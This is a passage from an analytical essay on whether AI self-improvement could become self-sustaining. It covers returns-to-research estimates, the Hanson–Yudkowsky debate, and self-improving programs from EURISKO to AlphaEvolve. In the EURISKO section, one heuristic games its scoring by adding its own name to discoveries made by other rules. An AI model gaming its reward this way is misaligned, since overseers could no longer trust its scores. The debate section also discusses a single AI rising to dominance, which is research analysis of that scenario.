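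- Algorithmic efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1, or threefold a year. This rate comes from estimates for language models in general.
- OpenAI's spending on compute grew at 1.3, or 3.7-fold a year.
- Its staff grew at 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year.
- The elasticity of research effort with respect to compute was 0.67.

The last number is a guess based on budgets. If a company divides its money sensibly between two inputs, each input's elasticity equals its share of the spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes compute's share 59 percent. The share rises to about 75 percent if the calculation counts only research staff, includes their equity, and covers a wider range of research spending. Ho and Whitfill used the middle of this range.

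Research effort then grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, which is about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, which is so close to the threshold that a small error in any of the four numbers would push r above it.

But in a software-only takeoff, the number of chips stops growing. If labour and compute combine according to a Cobb–Douglas function, only labour, which accounts for a third of the effort, can keep growing. The number to compare with 1 is then a third of 0.96, or about 0.32. This result is much more robust than the 0.96. It is 0.40 if compute's share is 59 percent, and 0.23 if the share is 75 percent. Efficiency would have to grow about thirtyfold a year for the result to reach 1.

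We can also do this calculation in terms of how much of the progress is due to labour. A forum comment, *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, assumes that each year algorithms improve three- to fourfold, hardware grows fourfold and staff doubles. It counts the doubling as only a 1.6-fold increase in labour because people get in each other's way. If nearly all of the improvement in algorithms is due to hardware, the returns to labour must be weak. On these figures, with 3.5-fold algorithmic progress, labour would have to account for at least 38 percent of that progress for the loop to sustain itself. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, it accounts for about 25 percent.

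### Can researchers replace chips?

The drop from 0.96 to 0.32 assumes the Cobb–Douglas case. If labour and compute are substitutes, 0.96 is the right number, and if they are complements, even a much higher r wouldn't be enough. Whitfill and Wu reached their two conflicting answers by comparing the price of labour relative to compute with the amount of compute used per employee at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

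They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 2.58 when they used raw computing power and at −0.10 when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Both results come from the companies' shift in spending from people towards compute over the decade. Raw compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, so the shift suggests that the companies were using it in place of people. But frontier experiments took a growing share of spending even as they got more expensive, which suggests that the companies couldn't do without them.

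There is a decent statistical reason to distrust the raw-compute version. If it were right, accounting for the size of each company's training runs shouldn't change the estimate, but it changes it completely. The frontier version, however, depends on the weakest data in the study. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The true ratio could be a half or ten without affecting the result, because a constant factor drops out of the comparison, but a ratio that changed over time would matter a great deal. As they acknowledge, holding it fixed amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and the frontier estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

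The rest of the data are not much better. There are 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The staff counts mix researchers with everyone else, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu found the same split between substitutes and complements in every check they ran, but checks on so few unreliable observations give the result only limited support.

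### Is the whole loop strong enough?

So far, AI's own contribution has appeared only in a thought experiment where AI systems replace human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop is self-sustaining with today's AI. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI builds from scores on many benchmarks.

They set r at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Across past models, each 2.7-fold increase in training compute has come with about 6.5 more ECI points, and they assume that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency is worth the same. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by at least 2.7, which means each ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15 percent. One ECI point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude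 Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's 2026 models.

To estimate how close AI progress has come to sustaining its own acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a later survey Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their work about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over this period.

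I would be too quick to treat 9 percent as a safe distance from 15.

The figure is an average over all 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising. The newest models could therefore pass the threshold even though the average is below it. The threshold could also be too high. They assume that efficiency grows threefold a year, but also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold. Using tenfold in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, in which case the loop would already be strong enough.

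Other corrections lower the estimated strength of the loop. The fourfold gain applies to human labour, which is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the 9 percent per point falls to about 3 percent, a fifth of what the loop requires.

The same quantity can also be estimated from spending. Older estimates suggest that one more ECI point has the same effect as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the AI. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the percentage increase in total research effort. To reach the 15 percent threshold, the share would have to be about half if the estimate is 30 percent, and practically all if it is 15 percent. No company publishes its share, but half would be far more than in 2024, when nearly all the money went on salaries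 and experiments.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more confident that the feedback loop is weak. He argues that, on the best current data, it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly and to take over a growing share of its own development, but he doubts that the process would become self-sustaining without a major conceptual breakthrough. He also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

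### Measuring efficiency and capability separately

In Tadepalli's model, two returns must exceed 1, one for the efficiency of AI researchers and one for the range of tasks they can do. For efficiency, he pools four estimates of growth, giving half the weight to the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Dividing the pooled growth rate of 0.92 by the growth rate of staff at the leading companies, 0.86, gives a return of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

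Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks with the automated ones ticked off, so he estimates the growth of capability indirectly:

1. METR's time horizon, at a success rate of 50 percent, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.
2. Better software accounts for about 46 percent of that growth, and more training compute for the rest.
3. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people.
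4. He compares the resulting rate of automation with the growth in research staff, allowing for how far one task can stand in for another.

The estimated return on capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate depends heavily on the third step, which uses only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task that took more than one hour lowers the estimate to about 1.4.

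Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges that the evidence allows. The returns on capability and efficiency both exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Only the return on capability did so in 37 percent, only the return on efficiency in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion, and it would be a poor estimate because the model leaves out experimental compute. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker of the two, which held in 80 percent of the draws.

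Naam points to data published by OpenAI that cast some doubt on the capability figure. The data show how often OpenAI's models complete real internal research tasks without human help. In the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, whereas METR's tests suggest a horizon of hours. This difference in level doesn't affect Tadepalli's calculation, which uses only growth. But July's results were about the same as the average for the whole period, and if the horizon on real research isn't growing, neither is the share of research that AI can do. Researchers may have given better models harder tasks, though, which would hide some improvement.

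### Where the disagreement comes from

These estimates differ mostly because researchers use different rates of efficiency growth and count different things as research input. The table combines Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for staff and compute with three published rates of efficiency growth.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Staff as the only input | Staff and compute | Staff and compute, with compute then held fixed |
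|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

Going from the slowest rate of efficiency growth to the fastest multiplies the result by almost six, and going from the left column to the right divides it by four. Two people can therefore do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about whether an explosion is likely. Someone who believes in tenfold growth and thinks clever researchers can make do with a fixed stock of chips will find it likely, while someone who believes in threefold growth and doubts that researchers can manage without more chips will find it far-fetched.

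Tadepalli found that knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome in his model, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did. His ranking doesn't cover the choice between the table's columns, because his model has no experimental compute to hold fixed. That choice may matter just as much, since every figure in the right-hand column is below 1.

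### Which way the data mislead

Some faults in the records make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill's count of language papers leaves out computer vision, although language models rely on residual connections (links that let information skip layers of a network), which owe much to vision research. Their company figures leave out universities. Research input has probably grown more slowly outside the leading companies than inside them, so a measure that ignores outside research exaggerates how fast total effort has grown. Correcting for this could raise the estimate greatly. Tadepalli gives a growth rate of about 23 percent a year for research and engineering staff across the whole sector. Using that rate instead of the growth in the companies' own headcount would have given him a return on efficiency of about 4.4. That is surely too high if many outside ideas fail at the scale of frontier models,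 a possibility that Ho and Whitfill raise.

Omitting the cost of training data probably biases estimates of r in the opposite direction. Some researchers think most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better training data, and companies disclose very little about what they spend on it. If that spending has grown faster than staff and compute, total research input has grown faster than measured, and r is lower than estimated.

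Dividing growth rates also assumes that progress has been steady. If progress was slowing down, the division overstates r, as it did for Stockfish, and if progress was speeding up, the division understates it. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for efficiency, and they suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. The data also cover different periods, since a common estimate of efficiency growth covers 2012 to 2023, while the figures for staff and compute mostly start in late 2022. If effort grew more slowly before then, dividing the older growth in efficiency by the newer growth in effort makes r too low.

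Some of the correlation between effort and progress may also arise because progress makes a field look promising, which attracts researchers. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate this effect from the effect of effort on progress in the Stockfish data, but didn't find one. They think the resulting error could make the estimated returns too high or too low.

The fault that matters most for a software-only takeoff is that much of the recorded progress depended on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compared older and newer model designs by retraining them with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the results to frontier scale. The innovations it could account for made training about 6,900 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run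 contributed a factor of 2,700 to that total, while those that help equally at every size contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

Much of the recorded progress therefore depended on growing computing power. Estimates of r from frontier models attribute all of that progress to research, so they are probably too high for a world in which computing power stops growing. In the extreme case, where only the factor of 2.6 counts, Tadepalli's return on efficiency falls from 1.07 to about 0.1. He chose to give that figure a sixth of the weight in his pool of estimates. This is a judgement call, and a different weight would move his central estimate to the other side of 1.

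The records are thinnest for recent years, which matter most. Estimates of training compute have been uncertain for models released since 2024, and without reliable estimates nobody outside the companies can tell how much progress came from better algorithms and how much from bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues took their growth rate for efficiency from a study published in 2024. They also assumed that companies still spend little on running AI as a researcher, but the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal AI coding has since risen a hundredfold in six months. If this use took an average of 5 percent of OpenAI's research spending over those six months, to use an invented figure, total research input would have grown more than a third faster than they assumed. Their r of 1 would then drop to about 0.7, unless efficiency growth had also sped up.

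## Analogies from evolution, economic growth and earlier technologies

Software records go back only a few decades and cover research done almost entirely by people. Another approach is to study past cases outside software in which something began to grow much faster. Forecasters call this reasoning from a *reference class*. They pick similar past cases, work out what usually happened, and adjust for known differences.

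Predicting from similar past cases works well on everyday problems. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of Christmas shopping. People more accurately predict when they will finish if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture this year's shopping in detail. Psychologists call the first approach the outside view and the second the inside view.

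The outside view works here because one Christmas is much like another. With AI, people disagree about which past cases are similar, so even those who take the outside view reach different predictions. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and predicted a continuing trend. Robin Hanson chose the arrival of farming and industry and predicted an enormous jump in growth. A commenter on an internet forum chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true, and predicted that nothing would happen.

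### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson worked out his version in the most detail. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output, starting two million years ago. He found long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by fairly quick changes to a much faster rate. These are the rounded figures from IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which he wrote in 2008:

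| Era | Time for output to double | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 |

Farming sped up economic growth about 250-fold, and industry about 60-fold. Another jump of that size would take the world economy from doubling every 15 years to doubling every three weeks to three months. Hanson's own range is a week to a month. That is closer to his 1998 model, in which the industrial economy has not yet reached its eventual doubling time of six years. He thinks machines that can replace human labour are the most likely cause, because no improvement to a single small sector could speed up the whole economy so much.

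So the outside view doesn't have to be cautious. But this forecast rests on two jumps in growth rate, or perhaps four if the growth of animal brains and of the universe count as eras. Hanson's figures for the hunting era, which covers more than 99 percent of the period, depend on two estimates of prehistoric population.

The data also fit one long acceleration. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post about economic history, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. These times look more like a single acceleration than a series of steady eras, though the acceleration stopped around 1975, since later doublings have taken 20 years or more. Hanson tested a single accelerating curve and found an average error of 10 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for a sum of four exponentials. But his sum had eight adjustable numbers,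 several more than a simple accelerating curve needs, so it was bound to fit more closely.

Hanson's preferred model also predicted that the industrial mode would overtake the older one in 2020, by which time output would be doubling every 12 or 13 years. Growth has instead slowed since the 1970s. Hanson never relied heavily on the pattern, and in 2008 he put the chance that it would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

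### The 2008 exchange

That number comes from a long argument between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself explosively.) Both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. Their largest disagreement was about whether a single hand-coded AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

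Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can dominate most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later it had lost most of its funding and broken up, and its tools had never made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson explains this by arguing that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

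Hanson thought the same was true of whole economies. The first form of life seems to have wiped out every rival, but the gains from farming and industry were much less one-sided, mainly because information leaks and competitors copy whatever works. He expected AI to spread like farming and industry.

Yudkowsky was astonished by the comparison with Engelbart, because a computer mouse doesn't improve its inventor's brain. He argued that throughout history, whatever did the designing has stayed almost the same while its products improved. Natural selection works the same way after producing cats as it did before, and scientists build on one another's discoveries with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be the first designer to redesign itself thoroughly, so he thought past economic growth was a poor guide to it. If he had to choose a comparison,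 he would choose the origin of life.

Yudkowsky also answered the point about leaks. He later argued that China has grown faster than Australia because it can import knowledge that others have already produced. Chimpanzees couldn't import human genes, so they fell further and further behind. Whether a leading AI stays ahead therefore depends on whether its rivals can copy its improvements, which we can't learn from the history of farming.

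Hanson's main reply was that economists' concepts deserved more trust than Yudkowsky's. Thousands of economists had tested theirs on many different cases over decades, while hardly anyone but Yudkowsky had used his concepts about "optimization". Hanson then tested Yudkowsky's concepts against history. If changes to the designing process matter most, he reasoned, the biggest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next biggest with cells, sex, writing and science. Of the five most dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two belonged in the second group and none in the first. He also argued that writing could not have caused the shift to farming, because few people could write then and what they wrote did little for crops. He added that an AI able to change its own design might lack the wisdom to change it usefully.

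Yudkowsky objected that fossils and populations are poor measures of how fast designs improve. A new kind of wolf that hunts 20 percent better but burns 10 percent more energy would replace the old kind, and there may be fewer wolves afterwards. He and Hanson also disagreed about why farming mattered. For Hanson it was the jump in growth. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky valued farming because settled life led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing.

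The wolf example is a fair defence, but it makes Yudkowsky's theory much harder to test. Hanson said that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he hoped there were some other data. Yudkowsky answered that he was using his ideas only to support rough conclusions, and that nobody needs a precise theory to believe that engineers who think a million times faster would make faster progress.

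That much is hard to deny, but it doesn't follow that the progress would keep accelerating or that a single system would get all the benefit, which were the claims in dispute. Hanson's concepts, on the other hand, have held up when tested in economies where every worker has much the same kind of brain and takes about twenty years to raise and train, but AI would change those conditions.

Since then, AI has developed differently from what either Hanson or Yudkowsky expected. Hanson thought the first human-level machines would probably be software copies of scanned brains, and Yudkowsky thought programmers would write them by hand. Today's systems are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a self-improving AI also works out how to predict the shapes of proteins on its way to dominance. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program designed by people,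 largely solved that problem in 2020. This history doesn't refute the argument about feedback, but it is a reason to distrust detailed stories about where feedback leads.

Hanson hasn't changed his mind about method. In *Vet Abstractions*, he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use untested concepts. In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he was still unconvinced by the arguments for putting a lot of effort into the problem.

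### Brains, chips and chess

Yudkowsky's 2013 report reviews the historical evidence at length. He starts by listing facts that seem to support different conclusions, and warns readers against choosing whichever one matches what they already believe. Three of these facts show how much depends on the assumptions.

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, and better organised. Each further step doesn't seem to have been much harder to evolve than the last. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and only about 1.8 million more to modern humans. Natural selection worked in the same way throughout. Yudkowsky concludes that constant effort brought steady gains, so a mind that used its own growing intelligence to improve itself should improve faster and faster.

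But perhaps selection for intelligence wasn't constant. It would have grown stronger as our ancestors came to compete more through intelligence and less through physical force. If it became ten times stronger while intelligence rose at a steady pace, each unit of selection produced a tenth as much improvement as before. The same fossils would then be evidence of steeply diminishing returns.

Yudkowsky's answer comes from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, so one with a 3 percent advantage has about a 6 percent chance. If improvements to the brain had come to add almost nothing to fitness, almost none would have spread and the brain would have stopped evolving. This is a good argument that they kept raising fitness, but it doesn't show that they kept producing large gains in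 intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if everyone was trying to mate with the cleverest partner available, a tiny mental advantage could have led to many more children.

Humans may also have got most of their advantage from a single change. Language let knowledge build up over generations, but it could only be invented once. Yudkowsky doubts that such a young species has already got most of the benefit, since people still can't copy a skill directly from one head to another. He may be right, but the evidence comes from only one species.

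Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law continued at the same rate after computers became far more powerful than brains, since better engineers should make chips improve faster. If the engineers themselves ran on those chips, each doubling would take less time than the last, as in Solomonoff's toy model. Yudkowsky doesn't take such numbers literally, but he thinks progress would be much faster than the old trend.

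The opposite reading rests on the fact that computers already help to improve computers. A passage quoted in *When Machines Improve Machines* describes how Intel uses computers containing its own chips to design the next generation, and no runaway improvement has followed. But people were still doing much of the thinking, and they weren't getting faster, which weakens the evidence. We can learn a lot about AI engineers from Intel's experience if the bottleneck is building factories and testing chips, but little if it is thinking.

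Yudkowsky suggests checking whether a field's equipment sits idle to tell whether equipment or thinking speed limits its research. Most laboratories close at night, so their equipment can't be what holds them back. Astronomers schedule every minute of telescope time, so thinking twice as fast would do little to speed up their research. AI companies keep their chips running day and night, so by this test AI research looks more like astronomy, which counts against Yudkowsky's own argument.

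In chess, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of points to a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Measured in rating points, the returns to computing power diminish sharply. But every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

Better software mattered too. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion operations per second, about a fifth of the computing power. It would be expected to take about 95 percent of the points in a match against Deep Blue. Yudkowsky thinks this shows how much an AI could gain by improving its code without waiting for new chips. But he grants that chess programs improved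 faster once programmers began to publish their code, which made him take Hanson's picture of widely shared progress more seriously.

### A curve that history could refute

Yudkowsky proposed an alternative to trading analogies. Each side should write down a curve, or a range of curves, for how much output it expects from each kind of investment, and say which past observations would rule it out. Someone could then put the curves into one model and see which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The last and hardest step would be to weight the surviving curves by how simple they are and how well they fit history, and calculate the odds of an explosion. He expected this work to answer a few yes-or-no questions at most.

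Human evolution counts against some possible curves relating hardware to intelligence. If intelligence always needed exponentially more hardware, it would be hard to explain how our ancestors became human without a hundredfold increase in brain size.

Researchers have done a fair amount of what he asked for. He wanted to know how chess programs improve with computing power and programmers' time, and Erdil and colleagues later fitted such an equation to Stockfish. Models derived from Jones's equation serve as the common framework, since optimists and pessimists can use the same equation and disagree about its parameters. Tadepalli's 200,000 draws are a modest version of the last step.

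Yudkowsky thinks that for a given amount of computing power, larger or faster minds beat more minds, and better-designed minds beat both. No number of chimpanzees can do the work of one human scientist. He cared about this point most, but as Ho and Whitfill objected, the fitted curves mostly leave it out. Fitting a curve for better-designed minds would require a record of research by minds of many different designs, and until recently there was only one design to study. Yudkowsky doesn't fit one in his report either.

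### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The curves relating progress to effort are much more reliable for human research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) compared the two in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the American economy. They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They then divided the growth rate of each field's output by that number, and called the result research productivity.

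"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity, the growth produced per researcher, fell in almost every case it examined. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth across the economy has slowed. Each researcher's contribution to growth has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or more than 5 percent a year.

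The number that matters for an intelligence explosion is r, not the 18-fold rise that sceptics often cite from these figures. Chip density grew at a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year and the number of researchers at about 7 percent, which gives an r of about 5. That would be far more than enough to sustain an acceleration if AI researchers multiplied in proportion to transistors and nothing else got in the way. The same study implies an r of about 0.3 for the whole economy and about 0.2 or less for corn yields.

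The reference-class problem recurs even within a single, careful study. AI research would be well past the threshold if it resembled chip research, but not close to it if it resembled growing corn. The direct estimates for AI software fall between the two, and many are near 1. The high r for chips, which may seem the natural comparison, depends on counting transistors. A measure of usefulness would give a lower figure, because a chip with a thousand times as many transistors isn't a thousand times as useful to its user.

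In every field the study covered, the researchers were human, and their numbers rose because governments and companies paid for more of them. The data therefore include nothing like a workforce that grows because its research succeeds. The figures also can't separate the difficulty of the remaining ideas from the inefficiency of large groups of people. Yudkowsky suspects that this inefficiency matters a great deal. For example, scientists may defend old theories until they retire, and AI might not.

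### How often does technology jump?

Averages over decades would also hide a sudden leap, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about most. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for past leaps in 37 technological trends, and Grace reported the results in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The group measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if the record for the tallest building had been rising by a metre a year, a new tower that beat it by 100 metres would count as a 100-year leap.

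They found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and five more that brought between ten and a hundred years' worth. The list includes the first nuclear weapons (for the energy released per kilogram of explosive), the first transatlantic telegraph cable, a material discovered in 1987 that superconducts at unusually high temperatures, and New York's George Washington Bridge. Chess programs did not make the list because their ratings never jumped by ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Their most notable jump, in 2008, was worth about four years.

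This makes a sudden leap in AI unusual but not absurd. Ten events in 37 trends isn't a reliable probability, though, because the group chose many of the trends after people suggested that something abrupt had happened in them. A trend picked at random probably has fewer leaps.

A leap also differs from an acceleration that sustains itself. The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record for the longest span, but it did not make the next bridge arrive sooner. Self-sustaining acceleration can also start without a leap. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. They pulled out a control rod a few inches at a time, and each time the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. After they pulled it out another twelve inches, each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 others, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes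 until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

That graph had no sudden jumps. Fermi announced beforehand that the curve would not level off this time, though anyone extrapolating from the earlier readings would have expected it to. He had no earlier reactors for comparison, but he knew how neutrons behave in uranium and had worked out roughly where the threshold would be.

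## Experience with programs that improve programs

Researchers can study AI self-improvement on a small scale by building programs that improve programs. If the gains stop, they can look for the part of the program that stopped them. Machines also do the research, a case that most of the software records don't cover. Fermi and his colleagues ran similar tests before building the Chicago reactor, measuring neutrons in smaller piles of uranium and graphite that couldn't sustain a reaction. But those piles contained the same materials as the reactor, whereas a self-improving program from the 1980s has very little in common with a modern language model.

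### EURISKO

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program called AM that explored mathematics. It started from set theory and rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers. It did this by making small changes to short pieces of code, guided by 243 rules of thumb, or heuristics. As its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the changes rarely produced anything useful. AM needed new heuristics for the new areas it had reached, but it couldn't find them.

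Lenat let the next program, EURISKO, work on its own heuristics. This went badly at first, as he describes in *EURISKO* (1983), because some heuristics contained more than a page of code and almost any change broke them. Over six years he split them into small labelled parts, cutting the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and EURISKO's changes began to make sense again.

EURISKO had a rule for generalising anything that often works. In one revision, it applied this rule to a heuristic that had worked many times, replacing an "and" with an "or" in the test for when the heuristic might be relevant. The new version passed that test more often but was not useful any more often, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, recorded how well each one did, and kept two of them, which in a small way improved its method of making improvements.

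EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most players at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won again in 1982. Lenat says the program mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which meant the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship.

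Lenat entered 146 concepts about the game into EURISKO by hand. During 1,300 hours of computing, he went through the results every morning, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit. The journalist George Johnson, writing for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, understated this role when he reported that EURISKO had discovered its design principles "with some help from its inventor".

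EURISKO did much less well at improving itself. In mathematics, it found 200 interesting concepts in 500 hours of running, but no powerful new heuristics specific to the subject. It occasionally sped up its own code by swapping one comparison for a faster one, but most such swaps were useless or harmful, and its attempts to rewrite the code that controlled it always caused bugs. One heuristic earned almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. Lenat had to put some code where the program couldn't change it. According to an encyclopedia entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, people also had to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics by hand for every new subject, which led Lenat to turn to Cyc, a huge database of common sense.

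EURISKO changed its own rules, but there is no record of whether later rules came more easily than earlier ones, which would help show whether its improvements compounded. For decades outsiders couldn't check much else either, because Lenat kept the code to himself and his papers said little about how he had implemented it. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files turned up in a Stanford archive in 2023, after Lenat's death had ended their password protection. The programmer seveno4 has since got EURISKO running on a modern version of the software it originally ran on, so researchers could now test how far it gets without Lenat's morning corrections. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich had already called AM a methodological failure because nobody did the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

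### What recent systems change and what they leave alone

Recent systems start with a language model that can already write working code, so their changes make sense far more often than EURISKO's did. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many such projects. Three of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine (Jenny Zhang and colleagues), AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind) and AIDE2 (the company Weco), change quite different things.

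| System | What changes | How a change earns its place | Reported gain | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | the code of a programming agent, including its tools | scores on two sets of programming tasks | from 20 to 50 percent of tasks solved on one set, and from 14 to 31 percent on the other | the language model, the tests and parts of the search |
| AlphaEvolve | a program that solves one particular problem | an automatic score for that problem | among others, a 23 percent faster step in training Google's Gemini models, which cut total training time by 1 percent | the language models during a run, and the scoring |
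| AIDE2 | the tools and instructions of a system that runs AI experiments | scores on separate benchmarks | better results than human experts | the outer loop that tests the changes |

AlphaEvolve improves one algorithm at a time. Since it runs on Gemini, finding a faster way to train Gemini can help improve AlphaEvolve itself. But at the six-month doubling time that Forethought settled on for algorithmic efficiency, a 1 percent saving equals about two and a half days of ordinary progress. AlphaEvolve would need to find another such saving every few days to contribute as much as the rest of the field, and the step it has just made faster has less room for further improvement.

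The Darwin Gödel Machine improves the tools around a model. Its gain is much larger, but it started from a simple agent, and the unchanging language model limits what even ideal tools can achieve. Its improvements might still compound for a while, because an agent that programs better should also be better at rewriting itself. But the score measures only how many programming tasks an agent solves, and an agent that solves many could still write poor successors. A later system, the Huxley Gödel Machine, addresses this by estimating how well an agent's whole line of descendants will do.

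AIDE2 comes closest to improving the ability to improve, because it changes a system for running AI experiments. But the loop that makes the changes doesn't improve. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, which also improves the method. It concludes that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind.

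Zhang and colleagues also find that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. When a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, the gains fade after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often make the answers worse. They explain this by analogy with John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines, arguing that a system needs to form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself to keep improving. This may be true of a system working in isolation, but breeders improved wheat for thousands of years without any description of its genes, by growing it and keeping the best plants. AI companies can likewise train a new model and test it.

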